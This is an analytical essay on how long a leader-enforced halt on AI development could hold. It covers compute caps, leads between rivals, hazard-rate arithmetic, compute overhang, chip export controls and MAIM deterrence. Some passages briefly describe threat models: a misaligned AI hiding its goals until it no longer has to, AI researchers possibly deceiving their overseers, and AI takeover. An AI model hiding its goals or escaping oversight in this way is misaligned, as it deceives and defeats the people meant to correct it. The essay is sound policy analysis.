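# How long a halt on AI development enforced by a leading AI actor could hold

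## What is a halt led by one AI actor, and how long do its advocates want it to last?

A halt on AI development stops the development of AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power. It differs from a slowdown, in which development continues at a reduced pace. Most advocates of a halt want to prevent superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task, and alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. Advocates fear that a superintelligence with other goals would escape human control, and that humanity would not get a second try.

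Some proposals start from a leader, meaning the company, state or coalition whose AI capability or control of AI hardware exceeds that of all others. Suppose the leader has models that can do much of an AI researcher's job, and concludes that a model one or two generations further on could be dangerous. It stops training larger models and tries to make its rivals stop too, since a rival that carries on will build such a model a little later. Nobody has built one when the halt begins, and the question is how many years can pass before somebody does.

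### Four ways for a leader to halt

Much depends on what the leader can do about everyone else.

A company can stop developing AI without anyone else's consent, which is the appeal of this kind of halt. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, calls one version "burning a lead": the company is far enough ahead to spend a while on safety work without falling behind. In the other version, "dropping out of the race", it stops even though rivals will overtake it. A lead is the time a rival would need, at its present speed, to reach the leader's present capability, so a company that burns its lead gets only that much time. If a company drops out, the danger from those still in the race remains.

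A state has more ways to enforce a halt. It can order the firms on its own territory to stop, and it can hold back firms abroad if it controls the chips they need. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A state that controls this supply chain can keep its rivals short of chips until they can make their own, without having to persuade them that AI is dangerous.

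The leading powers can also agree to stop together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty, led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. Carlsmith uses a small example to show that such a deal need not fail, contrary to the common assumption that each side does better by cheating. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it alone builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, the country does better to race too, but if the rival holds back, racing would raise the country's own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which few prizes would justify. There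 are therefore two stable outcomes, both racing and both waiting, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The example assumes that both sides believe the numbers. Carlsmith grants that a government that sees no danger will race whatever the others do. A participant in the online discussion of a plan by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, goes further, arguing that wherever two powers set the limit, each can gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it slightly, and that more fear of AI would only make them set the limit lower. That objection seems right about small violations but weaker about large ones, where the violator would also suffer the catastrophe. Either way, an agreement needs inspectors and a way to deal with states that refuse to join, as its drafters accept.

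Finally, the leader could enforce the halt with its own advanced AI, using it to find hidden data centres, monitor what chips are doing and detect forbidden research. A reviewer of the AI Futures Project's plan, *Plan A by AI 2040*, expects that slowing AI progress tenfold would take massive, intrusive surveillance aided by AI, and that better AI would improve the surveillance. But better AI also brings the danger closer, so the reviewer expects only a modest window between when AI can enforce a halt and when a halt comes too late, and thinks it would be hard to start a halt within it. The leader would also need to have AI close to the kind it forbids others to have.

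### Why most proposals limit training compute

Most of the detailed proposals limit the computing power used to make a model, rather than trying to define dangerous capability and ban it. The reasons for this lie in how developers build models.

A modern AI model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Developers start with random values and have computers adjust them repeatedly using enormous amounts of data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the reference point for AI hardware, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second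 at full speed and perhaps half that in real use. At the lower rate, the training would take one chip about 250 years, or a thousand chips about three months.

Training is a good place to intervene because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which draw a lot of power and come from a handful of suppliers. Inference, the running of a finished model, takes far fewer chips, and anyone with enough of them and a copy of the weights can do it. Once a dangerous model exists, somebody has to control every copy and every machine that could run one. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require much more invasive measures than their draft contains, so they want the halt to start before the dangerous training run.

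A compute cap, an agreed or legal upper limit on training compute, is only an indirect way to prevent dangerous AI systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute would produce such a system, so they set their limit low, somewhat below the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer obtains per unit of training compute, has also been improving fast. On the estimate they use, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. The danger level, the training compute that would be enough to produce a dangerous system with the algorithms available at the time, therefore falls while the cap stays fixed. For this reason, their draft also bans much research on better algorithms. They concede that this is normally a bad idea but say they see no way to avoid it.

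There are early signs that a limit on training has another weakness. Some newer models get part of their ability from long computation at inference, after training has ended, which such a limit does not restrict. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably have been sufficient if governments had adopted it soon, but that its technical basis could weaken with delay.

### From six months to several decades

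The periods that advocates ask for have grown. In March 2023 the signers of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to agree on safety protocols, but they did not stop. By October 2025 the institute was no longer asking for a fixed period. Its new statement, as You On AI's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. A halt on those terms would last until both conditions were met or the halt broke down.

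*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a course called Plan A, in which American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors would otherwise expect superintelligence in 2030. Most of that decade is a slowdown, and the actual halt comes in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached the level of top human experts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the choice of ten years in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks a few months would be too short because a capable system with the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer has to, so developers cannot find every fault by testing. They will probably have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart a training run with a different design, and these delays add up. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would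 probably be too short if only humans did the research. The plan relies on a very large number of human-level AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than people. They might finish the work in a few years once somebody has made sure that they are not deceiving anyone. If they fail, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely. The ten-year figure therefore depends on the hope that AI systems can do much of the research, and someone who doubts that such systems will be trustworthy has reason to ask for a much longer pause.

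ControlAI, a campaign group, asks for twice as long. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) sets out to solve the problem "for at least 20 years". National laws and new institutions would come first and, if governments carry them out correctly, should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for that long. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from breaking the arrangement, and scientists would use the remaining time to work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. *A Narrow Path* calls for a coordinated response and describes one imposed by a single power as dangerous in itself.

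MIRI's researchers speak of a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues accept that about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want provision for a longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments can end a long halt early if the problem turns out to be easy, whereas a short one may expire before the problem is solved. They would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success spanning years and agreed on which methods work. Even with alignment solved, governments would face mass unemployment, the misuse of AI by criminals and states, and the concentration of power in whoever controls the best systems. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want years, at least, to deal with these problems.

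Another reason to want a halt of decades is to give biotechnology time to produce people intelligent enough to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold this view. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), did most to bring a global ban into public debate. On its website, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that they want to hold out for "multiple decades". They think a monitoring regime should not last forever, and could not, because researchers would eventually find far more efficient methods or some rogue actor would get round the ban. A comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Yudkowsky as saying he no longer believes this civilisation would achieve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, unless intelligence augmentation came first.

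In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a participant who works on cognitive enhancement judged that genetically enhancing embryos would quite likely work within the next couple of decades, and that enhancing adults is a lot harder. The children would then need another twenty years or more to grow up and become researchers, for a total of roughly forty years, or thirty if the technique arrives early. One of the scenario's authors replied that he doubted enhancement matters as much as its supporters think, because cleverer people might also build superintelligence faster, and many of the people now racing to build it are already very clever.

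A few would wait longer still. Another participant in the same discussion argued for dismantling the chip industry and trying again in a hundred years, when the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. On this view, a long halt is worthwhile even without a plan for it, because the world tends to improve. Alexander, who contributed to Plan A but is not among its authors, expects waiting to make things worse. He argues that arms-control agreements collapse, training gets cheaper, and a secret project using the few chips that inspectors missed might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Risks that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also accumulate. He concludes that the right delay is decades, not centuries. However, most of these points concern how long a halt can last, and only the accumulating risks are a reason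 to end one that is working.

### The case against halting

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously do not want a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits for medicine, science and poverty reduction are great, and that AI can be built safely. He does want a slowdown under law, with limits on how far AI may take over its own improvement. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

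The point about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a company or a democracy stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that also binds China, if someone can verify that China complies. Amodei and MIRI disagree most over whether developers can make AI safe while still building it. Amodei believes they can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a different case, based on the interests of people now alive. They have on average about 40 years left. A superintelligence that cured ageing could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching still raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any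 x below about 97%. Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best delay is then usually a single-digit number of years, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

The result depends on its inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 33%. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and notes that earlier work which included them could justify very long delays. He also describes Yudkowsky and Soares as regarding doom as almost certain, and anyone who puts the risk above 97% can accept the formula and still want to wait.

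Carlsmith takes a position between these two, supporting the capacity to stop but wary of using it badly. An international halt tends to concentrate power in whoever runs it. It can also create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up unused during the halt and that developers can apply all at once when it ends. A halt that breaks down after ten years may leave the world in a faster race than the one it interrupted, so how likely a halt is to last matters even to people who are sure they want one.

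### What lasting for decades requires

That chance has a simple arithmetic. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per year that a halt still standing breaks down. A halt that governments end on purpose, because they have met their conditions, does not count as a breakdown. With a hazard of 3.5% a year the halt has a 96.5% chance of getting through any one year, and 0.965 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.49. When the risk is spread evenly through the year, the chance of lasting t years is

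e^(−ht)

and setting this equal to one half gives h = 0.693/t. An even chance of lasting 20 years therefore needs a hazard near 3.5% a year, and 30 years needs one near 2.3%. People who expect a broken halt to end in catastrophe will want better than even odds, and the demands then become severe.

| Years the halt must last | Highest yearly hazard for a 50% chance | For an 80% chance | For a 90% chance |
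|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.9% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These figures are for the total hazard from all causes. A halt can end because a rival catches up, a secret programme succeeds, or a new government abandons it, among other reasons. If the causes are independent, the halt's chance of lasting is the product of its chances of surviving each one, so the hazards in the exponent add. Even small hazards therefore add up. Five causes at 2% a year each make a total of 10% a year, which gives the halt about a 13% chance of reaching 20 years.

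The causes are often not independent, so adding up their hazards can give a total that is too high or too low. A war between the United States and China might end chip controls and treaty inspections in the same week. If each of those carries a hazard of 3% a year, and one percentage point of each is the same war, the total is 5% rather than 6%, which would count the war twice. One failure can also make another more likely. Smuggled chips may not end a halt by themselves, but they make a secret programme more likely to succeed and give law-abiding companies a reason to lobby against the rules. If each hazard is estimated as if nothing else had gone wrong, the sum will miss these effects and be too low.

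No one knows h either, and this uncertainty slightly raises the chance that a halt lasts. Suppose the true hazard is either 1% or 9% a year, with equal probability. The halt then has a 49% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 37% if the hazard were known to be 5%, the average of the two. The chance is higher because a halt with a 1% hazard would very probably last that long.

A hazard that rises over time lowers the chance of a long halt by more than that uncertainty raises it. The obvious reason to expect a rise is that training is getting cheaper, so more people can afford to train the forbidden system each year. A halt with a steady hazard of 1% a year has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, but the chance falls to 34% if the hazard starts at 1% and doubles every five years.

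## How much time does a leader buy by stopping alone?

When a leader stops alone, its rivals keep working, so its halt matters only until the nearest rival catches up. If the rivals continue at their present speed, the halt delays the first dangerous system by about the length of the lead, however long the leader stays stopped.

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead of its only rival and would build a dangerous system in January 2028. The rival would build one in October 2028. If the leader stops in January 2027, the rival reaches the leader's level that October, still has twelve months of work to do, and builds the system in October 2028. The halt delays the system by nine months, even if the leader stays stopped for twenty years. If the leader instead burns its lead, waiting until the rival draws level and then resuming at its old pace, both build the system around October 2028. Whether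 the leader drops out or burns its lead therefore affects who builds the system more than when it is built.

Copying shortens the delay. If the rival steals the leader's weights in April 2027, it catches up six months sooner, and the system arrives in April 2028, three months late instead of nine. A second rival can shorten the delay just as much. A company that is nine months ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American firm gains two months by stopping, unless the government stops the other firm too.

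Bostrom calls this kind of pause self-limiting and sees that as partly an advantage, since the pause needs no regulator and is unlikely to become a permanent ban. He adds that a competitor that catches up may find the case for caution strong enough to halt too, in which case the pause would last until the next competitor catches up.

### How long the lead is

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Independent measurements roughly agree. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed American ones on that index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January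 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese laboratories.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). This figure measures performance rather than time, and when the best models are near the top of a test, months of progress may add only a point or two to the score. Such a small gap can therefore be consistent with a lead of months. Any of these comparisons could also understate a company's lead if it keeps its best model for internal use.

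The leader could also have more time than its lead suggests, because a rival's current speed depends partly on the leader's work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project estimates the raw American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from distillation, the training of models on the outputs of stronger American ones, and from algorithms that Americans discovered. Without new American work, China would advance at perhaps half its current speed. If the United States stayed halted after China caught up, the total delay might exceed a year, but China would then build the system first. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again before that happens, and concludes that stopping alone gains "at most a year or so".

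Amodei once suggested, in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, using export controls to open a longer lead over China. If the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its own systems safe. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, those six months would use up half or all of it. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he hoped that companies and governments would coordinate to slow progress, giving "an extra year or two" for safety work.

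Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He still wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Under this plan, the lone halt is useful mainly as a first step toward negotiations, and a year may be enough for that.

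### What a compute advantage is worth

Hardware may be a more important advantage for America than its lead of several months, as Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A company with more chips can do research faster because it can run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work as researchers, though the returns diminish. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models.

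That conversion is close to a square root, and another model of research gives a similar answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress in software as proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With equal labour, 3.5 times the compute gives 3.5^0.45, or about 1.8, times the speed. Some of the extra chips can also run AI researchers, which adds labour, so 1.9 times seems a reasonable estimate.

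With 3.5 times as many chips, the American laboratory could slow down without losing its lead. If both companies turn compute into research equally well, it can match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% of its own chips (1 divided by 3.5) and use the rest for safety work and customers. It could do this for years, provided that the ratio of chips holds and China does not close the gap by copying.

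Extra chips help a leader much less if it stops completely, because a company that does no research gains nothing from being able to do it 1.9 times as fast. Its lead shrinks by a month every month, however many chips it owns. Once the halt ends, the chips can speed up research again. At 1.9 times the rival's speed, a leader that had used up a nine-month lead could rebuild it in about ten months, though only by racing to build the systems it had wanted to avoid. During the halt, it could also run many more copies of its existing models than China could. Parrack thinks that at equal capability the United States could field about nine times as many AI workers as China, for economic or military use. Once China's models were clearly better, more copies of older ones would be a poor substitute.

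Parrack explicitly defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed while companies continue to deploy AI, and does not propose a stop. If the leader matched China's speed, it would still approach the danger, though more slowly and with more safety work done, because both sides would continue development. The argument depends on export controls holding, and it weakens if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs in separate projects.

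### Why a halt delays danger by less than its own length

Even without rivals, a halt of six weeks may postpone dangerous systems by far less than six weeks. Anthropic chose such a halt in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. According to *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, and the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

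The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what such measures achieve. Lifland reports these median delays:

| Measure | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before it may assist AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
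| Every new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay achieves so little because most of the work continues. Researchers can still test new methods and prepare data, and they can use the chips reserved for the training run for experiments. The company also gets new chips. If its compute doubles every six months, it has about 17% more after six weeks, enough to finish a planned three-month training run nearly two weeks sooner. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even several times the estimate would be much less than six weeks.

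A waiting period works differently, because it applies again to each new model. Researchers always have to work with an older AI assistant, which delays the next model and, in turn, the assistant after that. These delays add up over several generations, which is probably why the later milestone slips by more than the wait itself. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The estimates for both waits also assume that companies keep to them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, and Lifland calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. If only one company waits, a rival may reach the milestones first.

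A lasting limit on research compute might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself once it does AI research. They roughly estimate that holding capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay this by about a year. In their illustration of a company's present spending, the share is 64%. They say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime.

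A leader that stops all capabilities research, not just one training run, still gains less time than the halt lasts if its stock of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this effect in its model of a paused laboratory, which reaches every later level of capability with more compute than it would have had without the pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing, the economist Li Gan shows how large the effect can be. Gan considers an 18-month period that begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually every mental task. In this scenario, compute quadruples every year and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research with a given model doubles in speed each year.

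Now let the leader halt for the first twelve months and then resume with its usual share of compute. The period ends at month T, where

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + (2^(12/12) − 1)

The term in brackets is the research the leader missed during the halt. The right-hand side comes to about 3.83, so T is about 23 months. A twelve-month halt delays the end of the period by only about five months. The first advances after the halt still come a year late, which gives a rival time to overtake, but later ones come closer and closer to their original dates.

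These five months depend on nobody making progress on capabilities during the halt, which is hard to ensure. The AI Futures Project considers a rule under which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. It warns that companies might generate training data for later use, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

### The rebound when a halt ends

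The faster progress after a halt comes from a compute overhang. Gan shows that catching up can either add to the risk or reduce it, although many people fear that the overhang would make a halt worse than useless. Risk here means the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI, and it has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance, not how fast.

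Take the least favourable case, in which safety researchers learn nothing during the halt. A halt of δ months then changes the total hazard by

δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × s(F) dF

Here F\* is the capability at which the leader stops, h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F, and s(F) is the time the leader's faster research saves per unit of capability after the halt. The integral runs from F\* to the end of the period. The first term is the risk from keeping the present model in use during the halt. The second is the risk avoided later because the leader spends less time with each stronger model. Step hazard cancels out, since the leader takes the same steps either way. The halt reduces risk if and only if the second term is larger than the first.

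In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month halt at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard and removes 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody learns anything during the halt. Starting later means waiting with a more dangerous model, and a halt that starts at month 12.8 or later does more harm than good.

The result depends on the assumption that taking a step twice as fast is no more dangerous in total. Gan acknowledges that catching up can add risk if the danger grows more than proportionally with speed, as people who worry about an overhang believe. This seems likely at very high speeds, when developers have less time to notice that something has gone wrong. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement.

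The benefit is much greater if safety researchers do learn something. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls to 20% when the leader halts for a year near the start and moves its research chips to safety work. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan had to infer it from the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy.

The leader can also avoid the rebound by holding back when it resumes. Gan calculates that after a year's halt, the leader could return to its original pace by using one eighth of its compute instead of one half. But a leader whose rival has just caught up has little reason to hold back.

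A leader can use its lead only once, so the timing of its halt matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, argues that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period and could even shorten it. Bostrom also favours a late pause, ideally once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists and researchers can study it directly. Gan finds that an early halt is best if safety knowledge keeps its value and is equally easy to gain throughout. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best time to start is about month nine. The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn about future models by studying current ones.

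The overhang grows with the length of the halt, so it is a bigger problem for international agreements, which might last for decades. The AI Futures Project compares the unused compute to "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms could both improve during a pause and then cause explosive advances before society had a chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control them. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that many actors might gather just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it lifts, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

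Other technologies offer little evidence of such rebounds. Among several hundred graphs of past technical progress, only the one for the world land speed record clearly shows an outside interruption followed by faster growth. The record stood still from 1939 to 1947 and hardly moved until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once cars could use them, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to its old trend. Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators also went through slow and fast periods, but for internal technical reasons. No rebound followed American Prohibition, which ended in 1933 after thirteen years. Industry had improved greatly in the meantime, yet Americans drank less afterwards than before.

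There are several possible reasons for this. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened in the 1970s, when strict guidelines followed a short suspension of recombinant DNA experiments. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields. A ban also reduces demand for whatever the banned technology uses, so a worldwide halt on AI would probably slow the development of AI chips.

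These reasons apply much less to a leader that stops alone. Its rivals keep buying chips, and so does the leader if it continues to serve customers. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction to cause rapid progress later. The restriction must end suddenly or fail through evasion, and progress must be able to return roughly to where it would have been. A lone halt could easily meet both, because a rival catching up would push the leader to restart at once, with its chips and staff still in place. The rebound is limited, however, because a leader in this position has only about a year to build up an overhang.

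## How could a leader make its rivals stop, and how long would its hold on chips last?

A leader that wants a halt to last more than a year has to hold its rivals back too. It can cut off the chips they train on, threaten to wreck their projects, or agree on limits with them and check that everyone complies. The United States has been cutting China off from advanced chips since October 2022, though it aims to stay ahead rather than to enforce a halt.

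### Why a few companies can hold up everyone else

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and at most of them the world depends on a handful of firms. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, prints them onto silicon wafers. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

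The leverage is strong because a rival needs all of these things to make the best chips in quantity, and the leader only has to withhold one. But several of the key firms are foreign, so the United States needs its allies to cooperate. It also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the buyer is.

Denying a rival chipmaking machines is likely to work for longer than denying it chips. A smuggler can hide chips in ordinary freight, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs the maker's engineers to keep it running. Peter Barnett of MIRI, in *The Closing Window* (2026), judges it considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold. He adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Chips also wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, so a rival that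 could not replace them would slowly lose its existing computing power.

### How chips get through

The easiest way round a ban on buying chips is to rent them. Chinese laboratories have trained models on American chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency for export controls, issued a rule whose stated purpose was to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

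The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips destined for a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

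The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre, or a linked group of them, can still supply Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a licence. Running at half speed, those chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. A Chinese company could apparently also rent from several unconnected data centres.

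Even so, the rule seems to hurt. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. If releases are a fair guide to speed, Moonshot would be working half as fast. If a leader stopped with a seven-month lead, a rival at half speed would take 14 months to catch up. That would be a real gain for the leader, but Moonshot would still be moving towards the danger.

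Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, which would also make it harder to later find all the world's chips and put them under inspection.

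The leader can also loosen its own export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the system, and formally withdrew most of it with the November 2026 rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a better chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Controls that change this often are a poor basis for a twenty-year halt, even if no rival ever builds an EUV machine.

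### When China could make its own

China already makes AI chips, but too few. Its leading chip factory, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Huawei was also drawing on a stockpile. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million processors for firms secretly acting for Huawei.

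Memory may be as serious a bottleneck as the processors. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that month that CXMT, the Chinese company best placed to make high-bandwidth memory, could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them. Chinese firms could cover part of the difference with stockpiled foreign memory until it ran out.

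China's chip supply was expected to fall further behind America's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output. American spending is one reason. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

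In the longer term, the hold on chips depends on when China has its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A year earlier, ASML's chief executive had said the ban on EUV exports would keep China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

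These estimates are closer than they look, because a first working chip comes years before chips in quantity. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but mass production with its machines began only in about 2019. China should be faster, since it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before. If it needs five to twelve years from its 2025 prototype, it would start making advanced chips in large numbers between 2030 and 2037. It could get there sooner by making very many chips with its older machines and accepting the waste.

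For a halt, the number of chips China has matters more than its share of the total. If China made only 250,000 Ascend 910Cs in a year, each worth about four-fifths of an H100, it would have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. Running at half speed, these could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about eleven hours. So even a shortage that leaves China far behind at the frontier leaves it with vastly more computing power than a strict halt would allow. The amount of computing power that is dangerous also falls as algorithms improve, so denial has to block a smaller supply of chips each year. Denying China chips can slow it for perhaps five to ten years, but cannot make it stop.

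### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

A state that cannot cut off a rival's supply of chips might threaten to destroy the rival's AI project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

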